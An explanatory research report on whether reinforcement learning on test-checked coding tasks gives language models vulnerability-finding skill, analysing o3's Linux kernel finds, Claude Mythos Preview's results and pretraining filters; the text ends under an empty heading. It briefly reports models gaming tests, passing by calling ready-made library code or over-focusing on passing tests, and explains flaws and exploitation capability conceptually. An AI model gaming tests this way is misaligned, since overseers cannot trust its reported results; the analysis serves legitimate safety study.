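# Reinforcement learning on test-checked coding tasks as a source of bug-finding skill in language models

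## How coding models are trained, and the argument at issue

Large language models are neural networks that write text, including program code, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In 2025, models that reason at length before answering began to find unreported security flaws in real software, including one in the kernel of the Linux operating system. Previously, human specialists did this work, as did fuzzers, which are programs that feed random inputs to software until something crashes.

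The source of the skill is not settled. One explanation is practice at ordinary programming. Developers give models coding problems, run each answer against software tests and reward the answers that pass. To do well, a model has to get good at working out what code will do, and finding security flaws takes much the same skill. If this explanation is right, a model could learn to find flaws without having read about them. That would weaken one proposed safeguard, the pretraining filter, which removes chosen material (here, text and code about computer security) from the data a model first learns from.

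### What each stage of training learns from

Pretraining comes first. The model reads an enormous body of text and code, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability that training pushes up as

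$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true or the code works. What comes out is a base model.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes all the training stages of a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. JetBrains pretrained the model on about 10.6 trillion tokens, raising the share of code from 23% in the first phase to 59% in the last. The code included raw files from public repositories, which the model went through three times, as well as commit messages, code reviews and generated tests. So a base model has probably been trained on a lot of material about how programs go wrong, even if none of it was about hacking.

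The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For Mellum 2, these included solved programming problems, chat, and recorded sessions in which an agent navigated a codebase, edited it and checked the result. The model still learns token by token, but from a much narrower and more deliberately chosen set of texts. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out a weakness of this method: the model always continues from a correct beginning during training, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

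Reinforcement learning removes that mismatch because the model learns from its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a problem, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kojic and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 256 problems at every training step and ran 500 steps for one version of the model, or about two million attempts in total. Only 22% of the problems were code, and the rest were mathematics, tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and general knowledge. JetBrains's own coding tasks covered twelve languages and included writing new programs, debugging from an error report, and "security hardening", which means making code more resistant to attack.

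The order of the stages is conventional, but not all developers follow it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For its successor, they alternated the two methods. "Post-training" usually refers to everything after pretraining, whatever the order.

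### Rewards, reasoning and tracing

A verifiable reward is one that a program or rule can compute without human judgement. If the answer to a sum is 12, for example, the model gets a reward of 1 for a final answer of 12 and 0 for anything else. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. A checking function replaces the reward model, which is a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer.

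A test-based reward is a verifiable reward for code that passes software tests. *ExecVerify* (2026) gives the common form:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of passed tests}}{\text{total number of tests}}$$

Code that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7. Other developers pay only for a complete pass.

Some verifiable rewards on code don't use tests, and this distinction matters for the argument below. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model receives a finished program and an input and predicts what the program will print, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This gives it direct practice in execution tracing, which means working out step by step what a program does from its source code alone. For example, if x starts at 3 and the program subtracts 2 as long as x is above 0, the final value is −1, after two rounds. *CodeReasoner* (2025) treats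 judging whether a given statement will run as the same ability. Under a test-based reward, a model practises tracing only indirectly, to the extent that tracing helps it write code that passes.

Base models can already predict the output of some code. Before any post-training, Mellum 2 did this correctly for 43.9% of the problems in CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions.

Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. JetBrains, for example, made two models from the same base, an Instruct version that answers at once and a Thinking version that reasons first. Extended reasoning, by contrast, means using more reasoning tokens on a task at answer time, without changing the weights. *CWM* (2025) reports, for example, that a coding model from Meta scored about 67% on CRUXEval's output questions when it answered immediately and about 94% when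 it reasoned first, using an average of 1,164 tokens.

Better understanding of code and longer reasoning are easy to confuse because reinforcement learning tends to produce both. Guo and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct final answers, without constraining how it reasoned, and its answers grew steadily longer during training. A model trained on coding tasks may therefore find more bugs because it understands code better, or just because it thinks for longer.

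Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Building the attack, called an exploit, is a further task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Anthropic's model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate from one another, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

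The last term is a measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early coding model Codex on 164 handwritten problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. They estimated pass@k by drawing $n$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and averaging

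$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model solves some problem in 2 of 200 attempts. Its pass@1 there is 1%, and its pass@100 is about 75%. Training that lifted pass@1 to 75% would look like a new skill to anyone who saw only single attempts, when the model could do the task all along, now and then. Researchers call this elicitation: making an existing skill appear reliably.

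### A function that passes its tests

The following C function, invented for illustration, copies a name out of a message. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, and the name follows.

```c
/* msg holds msg_len bytes (at least 1); out has room for 256 */
int read_name(const unsigned char *msg, size_t msg_len, char *out)
{
    size_t n = msg[0];         /* length, as stated by the sender */
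    memcpy(out, msg + 1, n);   /* copy n bytes of name */
    out[n] = '\0';             /* mark the end of the text */
    return (int)n;
}
```

Suppose there are three tests. The message 3, A, n, n should give "Ann" and the number 3; the message 5, M, a, r, i, a should give "Maria" and 5; and a single 0 should give an empty name. The function passes all three, so it receives the full test-based reward.

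Suppose somebody sends a two-byte message containing the number 200 and the letter A. The function sets n to 200 and copies 200 bytes, starting from the letter. Only the first of those bytes belongs to the message. The other 199 lie past the end of the buffer (the block of memory that holds the message) and contain whatever the program stored there. If the program later sends the "name" back, it may reveal passwords or encryption keys to the sender. The bug occurs because the function never compares n with msg_len. Adding `if (n > msg_len - 1) return -1;` before the copy would fix it.

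In the coding task, the model writes a function from a description and is finished when the function gives the right results on inputs someone else chose. In a vulnerability search, the model starts with code that already passes its tests and has to find an untested input that exposes a flaw, without knowing in advance whether one exists. Both tasks involve following n from the line that reads it to the line that uses it.

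How much of that step a test-based reward teaches seems to depend on how adversarial the tests are. A fourth test that gave a false length and expected −1 would have reduced the function's reward by a quarter, but many test suites lack such a test. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model can pass the tests and still be wrong on the inputs they leave out. Its reward comes from a program verifier, which has to prove, among other things, that array accesses stay within bounds for every possible input. A function like read_name would fail this check. Models can also learn bad habits from incomplete tests. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level graphics-processor code but passed the tests by calling ready-made library modules.

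### The argument

The nearest thing to a published statement of the argument comes from a developer. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which arose as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". That is weaker than it may sound. It names three improvements without saying which did the work, mentions neither tests nor rewards, and leaves open how much security text the model read in pretraining. The full argument needs four premises:

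1. Reinforcement learning with test-based rewards improves execution tracing.
2. Better execution tracing yields better vulnerability discovery.
3. The gain in vulnerability discovery comes from post-training and not from security text seen in pretraining.
4. A developer who filters security text out of the pretraining data will still do reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Therefore the filter does not prevent vulnerability discovery.

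Premises 1 and 2 could both be true and the filter could still work, because tracing may help only a model that already knows what a flaw looks like. In the example above, a model can find by tracing that nothing limits n, but it needs security knowledge to see that a stray read can leak a password, although an ordinary C textbook might well supply that knowledge. Premise 3 is meant to close this gap, and the argument probably depends on it most. The conclusion could mean that the filter makes no difference at all, or, more weakly, that it makes a model worse at finding flaws but leaves it good enough to be dangerous. The weaker reading is enough to show that the filter fails to prevent discovery.

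To test premise 1, researchers would need to take one model, train it only on writing code with test-based rewards, and measure how well it traces code before and after. Training on output prediction wouldn't test the premise, because it teaches tracing directly. Comparing a finished product like Mellum 2 before and after training wouldn't either, because more than three quarters of its practice problems were not code.

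Testing premise 2 also requires an intervention. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so a correlation between tracing and bug-finding scores across many models would show little. Improving only a model's tracing and then testing whether it finds more flaws in unfamiliar code would show more. So would checking whether the model missed flaws because it lost track of the program or because it followed the program correctly but didn't recognize the danger.

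The cleanest test of premise 3 is to pretrain two models, one with security text and one without, give both the same post-training, and compare what they find, but this is expensive. A cheaper test is to measure pass@k at large k on the base model. If the base model already finds a flaw once in 200 attempts, the skill came from pretraining and post-training elicited it, though this doesn't show which part of pretraining was responsible. A popular piece of evidence, noted by Carlini and colleagues, is that a flaw nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data. This rules out that the model remembered the particular bug, but it may still have learned from thousands of write-ups of similar ones. It is also unclear what counts as security text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites work showing that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless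 documents, and a commit message that explains a missing length check is presumably an example.

Premise 4 is a claim about companies, so the evidence would be what they disclose about their training and what they stand to lose. The commercial motive is clear. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and can also be misused in cyberattacks. Disclosure provides less evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. JetBrains's mix of coding tasks included security hardening, and a developer serious about the filter would presumably drop such tasks along with the security text. The argument would then require the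 remaining tasks to teach the skill by themselves.

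## What reasoning models' vulnerability finds show about their cause

Any explanation of the skill has to fit the finds that first showed it, and two sets of those are public in enough detail to examine. In May 2025 a security researcher used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's count had found thousands of serious flaws. Both the researcher and Anthropic were reporting their own work, and neither was trying to test why the models could find the flaws.

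### Heelan's experiment with o3

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes a benchmark that led to the discovery of that vulnerability. He had already found another flaw by hand while auditing ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When o3 came out, he wanted to see how often it would find the flaw he had found by hand.

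The flaw was a use-after-free, in which code keeps using a block of memory after the program has freed it. The system may by then have given the block to another part of the program, in which case the code reads or overwrites the new contents. An attacker who controls those contents may be able to take over the program, or the whole machine if the flaw is in a kernel.

This bug, CVE-2025-37778 (a CVE number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability), is in the code that logs users in through an authentication system called Kerberos. If a client asks to log in on a session that is already valid, ksmbd frees the object describing the current user, then calls a second function that normally supplies a new one. An attacker can make that function fail before it does so. The session then still holds the address of the freed memory, and other parts of ksmbd still use that address. To find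 the bug, a reader has to work out how to reach this code with a valid session, notice when the second function leaves the address unchanged, and find code elsewhere that uses it afterwards. Heelan thought he could explain all of this to a colleague in ten minutes.

He gave o3 the code that handles login requests, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests, passes them on and closes the connection, about 3,300 lines or 27,000 tokens in total. He selected the code this way because an automated tool could do the same for every SMB command. However, he chose the depth of three because the bug required it, so his knowledge of the bug shaped the input a little.

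In the prompt, he told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, described ksmbd and the attackers it has to withstand, and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He hadn't tested whether this wording helped, and he compared using it to saying a prayer. o3 had no tools, so it couldn't run the code, search the rest of the kernel or use a debugger. He sent the same query 100 times and also tried two Anthropic models on the task. He then ran o3 another 100 times on a larger input with the handlers for all SMB commands, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens.

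| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the Kerberos bug |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

For o3 on the smaller input, he also counted 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false positives. With the 8 successes, that adds up to 102 results from 100 runs. Perhaps two runs produced both a correct report and a false one, or one of the figures is wrong. The files he published don't show which. According to the listing in Shenlong's *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*, they contain the prompts, the code and one sample report each for o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but no raw results.

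While reading the other outputs from the larger input, he found a report of a use-after-free he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. The bug became CVE-2025-37899. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

### The logoff bug as a tracing problem

An SMB client can hold several connections to a server and, since version 3.0 of the protocol, attach more than one of them to the same session. ksmbd serves requests in separate threads, which run at the same time. Suppose a client attaches connections 1 and 2 to one session, sends an ordinary write request over connection 2 and logs off over connection 1. The two threads can then interleave like this:

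| Step | Thread serving connection 1 (logoff) | Thread serving connection 2 (write) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Looks up the session and registers that it is using it |
| 2 | Waits until connection 1 has no other requests running | Continues with the write |
| 3 | Frees the user object | |
| 4 | | Reads the user object, which is now freed memory |
| 5 | Clears the session's pointer to the user object | |

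In step 1, the write thread adds one to the session's reference count, which tracks how many threads still need the session and keeps it from being freed too early. The user object inside the session has no such protection. If step 4 happens after step 5, the thread follows an empty pointer and crashes, which is less serious. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms the bug with a slightly different second request, which asks to attach a new connection to the session while the logoff is freeing it.

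Before the logoff code frees the object and clears the pointer, it waits for running requests to finish, but only those on its own connection. The object belongs to a session that other connections may share, so a request on one of them could still be using it. The code looks careful when read on its own, and seeing the bug requires keeping track of two paths through the program at once. o3 had to do this from the source code alone. This find is therefore fairly good evidence that a reasoning model can do execution tracing on real software, and on a hard kind of program.

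The logoff bug fits less well with the premise that test-based rewards taught the skill. A typical test sends one request, checks the reply and sends the next, and the faulty code would pass it every time. Even a test with two connections would catch the bug only if the timing happened to be right. Training on tests therefore probably gives models little direct practice with such bugs, so the explanation works only if a habit learned on simpler code carries over.

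The prompt also told o3 to look for a use-after-free bug, so the task required less security judgement and was mostly tracing. It still required knowledge of what "use-after-free" means, so the experiment can't show what tracing would achieve without any security knowledge.

The skill was uneven across o3's reports. Heelan had proposed fixing the Kerberos bug by clearing the pointer right after freeing the object. When he read o3's logoff report, he realised that this wasn't enough, because the logoff code already did that and another thread could still run between the two steps. He went back to o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos bug and found that some made the same mistake while others pointed out the problem. OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, records a further kernel fix for this gap.

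A reader of his post objected that the new bug closely resembled the old one. Both bugs do free the same object in the same component, and the prompt named the type of bug, which limits what the find shows. But the prompt, as he describes it, contained no account of the first bug, so o3 wasn't simply finding a variation on an example.

### What the counts can support

On the smaller input, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the Kerberos bug 11 times between them in 200 runs. If the two models were equally good at it, those 11 successes would fall at random among the runs, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would be

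$$p = 2\sum_{x=8}^{11} \frac{\binom{100}{x}\binom{100}{11-x}}{\binom{200}{11}} \approx 0.21$$

This is Fisher's exact test, and the factor of 2 counts splits in either direction. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Heelan describes the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. He would have needed over 300 runs per model to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between 8% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

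The evidence for a difference between o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is stronger. The same test gives p of about 0.007 for 8 finds against 0, so o3 was very probably better at finding this bug. o3 found the bug 8 times on the smaller input and once on the larger one. That difference has a p of about 0.03, which supports his view that performance fell as the amount of code grew.

All of these figures concern only the Kerberos bug. More runs would give a better estimate of how often each model finds it, but wouldn't show how often the model finds other bugs, and the models' ranking might well change from one bug to the next. For comparing the models' general ability, testing them on a few dozen bugs would be more useful than a few hundred extra runs on this one.

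Low success rates also change what it means for a model to be able to find a bug. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, so the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of at least one find is

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-q)}$$

A 90% chance of finding a bug at least once takes 28 runs at a success rate of 8% per run, 76 at 3% and about 230 at 1%. Taking the measured rates at face value, 76 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have had the same chance of finding the Kerberos bug as 28 runs of o3. The better model's advantage is then that it needs fewer runs, provided someone can sort the true reports from the false ones. Chance also played a part in the experiment itself. With a true rate of 1%, a hundred runs find nothing 37% of the time, so if the logoff bug was about as hard to find as the Kerberos bug was on the larger input, the experiment could easily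 have missed it.

### What else differed between the models

Even a firm lead for o3 wouldn't show what caused it. OpenAI trained o3 and Anthropic trained the two Claude models, with different pretraining data and post-training, and the models probably differ in size. o3 was also the newest of the three. The amount of reasoning in each run may have differed, which could matter a good deal by itself.

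The comparison of 8 with 3 is between two models that were both trained with reinforcement learning, in unknown amounts, so this training is not a clear difference between o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 to reason at length before answering, according to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. The card also has a section on the model's excessive focus on passing tests, which suggests that passing tests counted in its training as well.

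Comparing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 3.7 comes closer to a controlled experiment, since both have the same developer and extended thinking was new in 3.7. But the difference of 0 finds against 3 is weak evidence (p is about 0.25). The training data also differed, and reinforcement learning wasn't new in 3.7. Anthropic describes using it to make Claude models follow a set of written principles, which is very different from rewarding code that works.

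It is also unclear whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 used extended thinking, which users can switch on or off. Heelan doesn't say which setting he used, and he didn't address this when replying to a reader who asked about the thinking mode. He noticed that o3's reports read like finished bug reports, while Claude's read like a work log. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a commenter called KTibow suggested that Claude had to mix its thoughts into the report because it had no separate space to think in. If this is right, the experiment compared a model reasoning at length with one that could only reason in its answer.

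### Who credited reinforcement learning

Heelan wrote that o3 marked a leap in language models' ability to reason about code, but he named no cause for the leap, and his post doesn't mention reinforcement learning. He told a sceptical commenter that by "reasoning" he meant only that o3 had solved the problem, which he would also say of a fuzzer. His claim is about o3's results and leaves open what training or process produced them, so it doesn't support the reinforcement learning explanation.

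Heelan's later work, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, points towards other causes. It describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that wrote more than 40 exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent running on Opus 4.5 had also found the flaw. Heelan attributes the results to the agents' ability to search with suitable tools, an automatic check on whether a solution works, and the number of tokens he could afford. He adds that the model needs some baseline ability to make sensible decisions during the search. Training might be the source of that ability, but he doesn't discuss where it comes from.

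Other people gave similar explanations. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, reproduces a post in which a user called phbenz attributes o3's find to repeated runs, because more attempts cover more of the code. It also reproduces a post about Slice, a tool that uses conventional program analysis to choose the code that GPT-5 sees. The post claims that GPT-5 can reliably find the Kerberos bug with Slice's help. If so, most of the improvement from 8% came from a newer model, a better choice of code or both, and nobody has separated the two effects.

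Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, saw many AI-written bug reports arrive over time. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, it credits the sudden improvement in their quality to more capable models and to its own better methods of steering the models and filtering their output. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a security blog post, emphasizes agents that get feedback from running their attempts. All these people could see the tools and the budgets but not how the developers had trained the models, so they understandably credited what they could see. The case for reinforcement learning as the cause of o3's find is therefore an inference from o3's good performance and the fact that it belongs to a class of models that developers train this way.

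### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic knows how it trained its own models, so its account could in principle be more informative about what caused their bug-finding skill. Carlini and colleagues used a very different set-up from a single query to o3. They put the model in an isolated container with a project's source code and a working copy of the program, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program, add debugging code and test its guesses. They ran separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain bugs, and had another copy review the reports.

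For memory errors, they also had AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program touches memory it shouldn't. This removes most false alarms regardless of the model's judgement. When the team used Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox earlier, all 112 bugs it reported to Mozilla were real, whereas o3, with nothing to check its reports against, produced 28 false ones.

The tools make these finds harder to use as evidence about execution tracing. A model that can run the program can try an input and see what happens, so it has less need to predict the result. On this point, o3's single find is better evidence than thousands of finds by a model with a debugger.

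Some of the bugs Mythos Preview found would be hard to hit by trial and error, though. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. H.264 video divides each frame into one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The entries are 16-bit numbers, which can't go above 65,535, and FFmpeg initially fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices is a 32-bit number, and FFmpeg doesn't limit how high it can go. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one gets the number 65,535. The program then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block in the same slice, and writes outside its memory.

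Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so neither normal use nor tests on normal files would trigger the bug. Carlini and colleagues trace the mistake to 2003 and say that a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability, which fuzzers and human reviewers then missed for 16 years. They don't consider it a critical flaw. To find it, someone has to compare the sizes of two numbers in different parts of the program and work out what happens when the program uses them together, which is close to the kind of tracing the argument is about.

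The largest comparison between models used OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source projects that developers test continuously with fuzzers. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects and graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a few at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

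Mythos Preview caused a basic crash at about 8.5% of entry points, against less than 4% for Opus 4.6. With 7,000 attempts per model, luck can't plausibly explain the gap. But the two generations of models may also differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and how long they reason, and running more attempts doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

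The only evidence about the cause is still Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the model to have these skills, and that they followed from general gains in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This denial is somewhat informative, because some developers say they do train models on security tasks. How informative it is depends on what "explicitly" means. In the next sentence, Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them, but they don't say whether patching was among its training tasks. If it was, the model had practised on code with known security holes, even though nobody was aiming to teach it to attack.

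Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has sections on evaluating the model's training environments and on monitoring its reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was part of the training. But this doesn't establish how many of the environments were coding tasks, or how many of the coding tasks used tests as the reward. The gains in "code" could have come partly from a larger base model trained on more code.

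The post contains evidence about pretraining that counts against the filter-proof reading of Anthropic's statement. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's success partly to its "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They also say that, when asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. So Mythos Preview had evidently learned from security write-ups, and its developers thought that knowledge of old bugs helped. They may be wrong about how much it helped, but because the model had read this material, its results can't show what a model without it could do.

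Some readers have read too much into the statement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. That would strongly support the argument if true, but the published statement describes only the purpose of the training, so it doesn't establish what the training contained.

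### Discovery and exploitation

The argument is about finding flaws, but much of what was new in Mythos Preview was its ability to exploit them. Anthropic took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked each model to build a working exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model had 250 trials, five for each of 50 flaws. The article also reports that every trial began with a known crash, that the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, and that nobody had independently repeated it. The gain in exploitation was about ninetyfold, compared with a little over twofold for basic crashes on OSS-Fuzz.

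Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch AI considers this a clear jump.

It found the evidence on discovery much harder to interpret. The best models scored so close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the benchmarks could no longer separate them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so many more people were looking for vulnerabilities. Running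 an older model on the same scale could have produced a similar rise.

The costs that Carlini and colleagues report show that a search depends heavily on its budget. They ran the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

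Epoch AI thinks two further cases suggest that earlier models were already good at discovery. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. However, curl is only one project, and there may have been little left to find. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

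The later OSS-Fuzz results that Epoch AI cites also show a moderate difference in discovery. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5% and the newer Mythos 5 in 80%. These rates are so far above the April figures that Anthropic must have changed the test, so only comparisons within each set mean much.

If models were already finding serious bugs before Mythos Preview, the training of o3, Opus 4.6 and their contemporaries matters most to the argument, and Anthropic's statement doesn't cover it. The statement comes right after a description of exploits and severe crashes, so the improvement it explains may be mostly in exploitation.

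Epoch AI sees two practical advantages in Mythos Preview's bug-finding: fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. Later counts qualify both. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate flaws from 281 projects, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Of those, 90.8% were real, but Anthropic probably hadn't picked them at random, so the rate for the rest may be lower.

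The evidence conflicts on how well the model rates severity. The contractors whom Carlini and colleagues hired agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Help Net Security looked at the 27 flaws that had received CVE numbers by late May and found that outside scorers and maintainers disagreed with the model on 14, with the model overstating the danger in 13 of these. They agreed with only one of its eight "critical" ratings. In one case, the attack required a credential that would already have given the attacker a privileged position. Whether a credential does that depends on how people set up the software, which is hard to learn from the source code. One would roughly expect a model that is better at tracing code than at judging security to find real flaws but overrate their severity. However, a human expert who saw only the source code might make the same mistakes, so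 the pattern is at most a weak hint that tracing code is the stronger part of the model's skill.

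## What rewards from tests teach about following code

Outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained o3 or how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, so they can't tell what led these models to find the bugs they did. Researchers working with smaller, open models can change one part of the training at a time and measure the effect. Most of the evidence on premise 1, that test-based rewards improve execution tracing, comes from such experiments.

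### From a test result to a change in the model

Nearly all of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of different attempts. A program runs each attempt against the tests and gives it a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares the attempt with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

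$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give other values:

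| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on what the model learns. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains a pass only about 8% of the time. GRPO can only build on solutions the model already produces occasionally, so it depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

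Developers choose their problems with this in mind. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared coding problems for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA removed problems that an older 7-billion-parameter model solved in all eight attempts and those that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight, which left 9,800 problems.

### How credit reaches a habit

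A repair task could use the read_name function from earlier. The model receives the function and a report that it returns 200 instead of −1 for a two-byte message with a stated length of 200. To fix this reliably, the model has to locate the fault by following the bad value back to the line that sets n, and predict that n is 200 while msg_len is 2. It should also check its hypothesis by going through the corrected function with this message and with a valid one. These steps all involve execution tracing, which presumably makes an attempt more likely to pass.

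But GRPO doesn't score these steps separately. If the final code passes, every token in the attempt gets the same positive advantage, even if the attempt included a wrong guess, a muddled trace and a lucky correction. *ReCode* (2025) criticises test-based rewards for measuring only whether the finished code is correct, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

A habit therefore grows stronger only if it turns up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. If it makes no difference to the pass rate, training neither strengthens nor weakens it on average. Suppose a model checks its hypothesis in half of its attempts, and passes 30% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. With large groups, the average advantage is about +0.12 for attempts with the check and −0.12 for attempts without it. Each attempt gets +1.73 if it passes and −0.58 if it fails, so the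 habit's average effect is small compared with the variation between attempts, but over hundreds of thousands of attempts it can still change the model's behaviour.

Test-based rewards can teach a model to trace code only if tracing helps it pass tests. *ExecVerify* provides some evidence that it does. With test-based rewards alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model from Alibaba, averaged 53.9 on code-writing benchmarks. A copy that first practised following individual execution steps, including the values of variables, averaged 57.1 after the same test-based training. Copies that first practised only predicting inputs and outputs gained at most one point, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

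*ExecVerify* can also count against premise 1. Practising tracing before training with test-based rewards added 3.2 points, which suggests that the model would not have learned some useful tracing skill from those rewards alone.

### What a passing test leaves out

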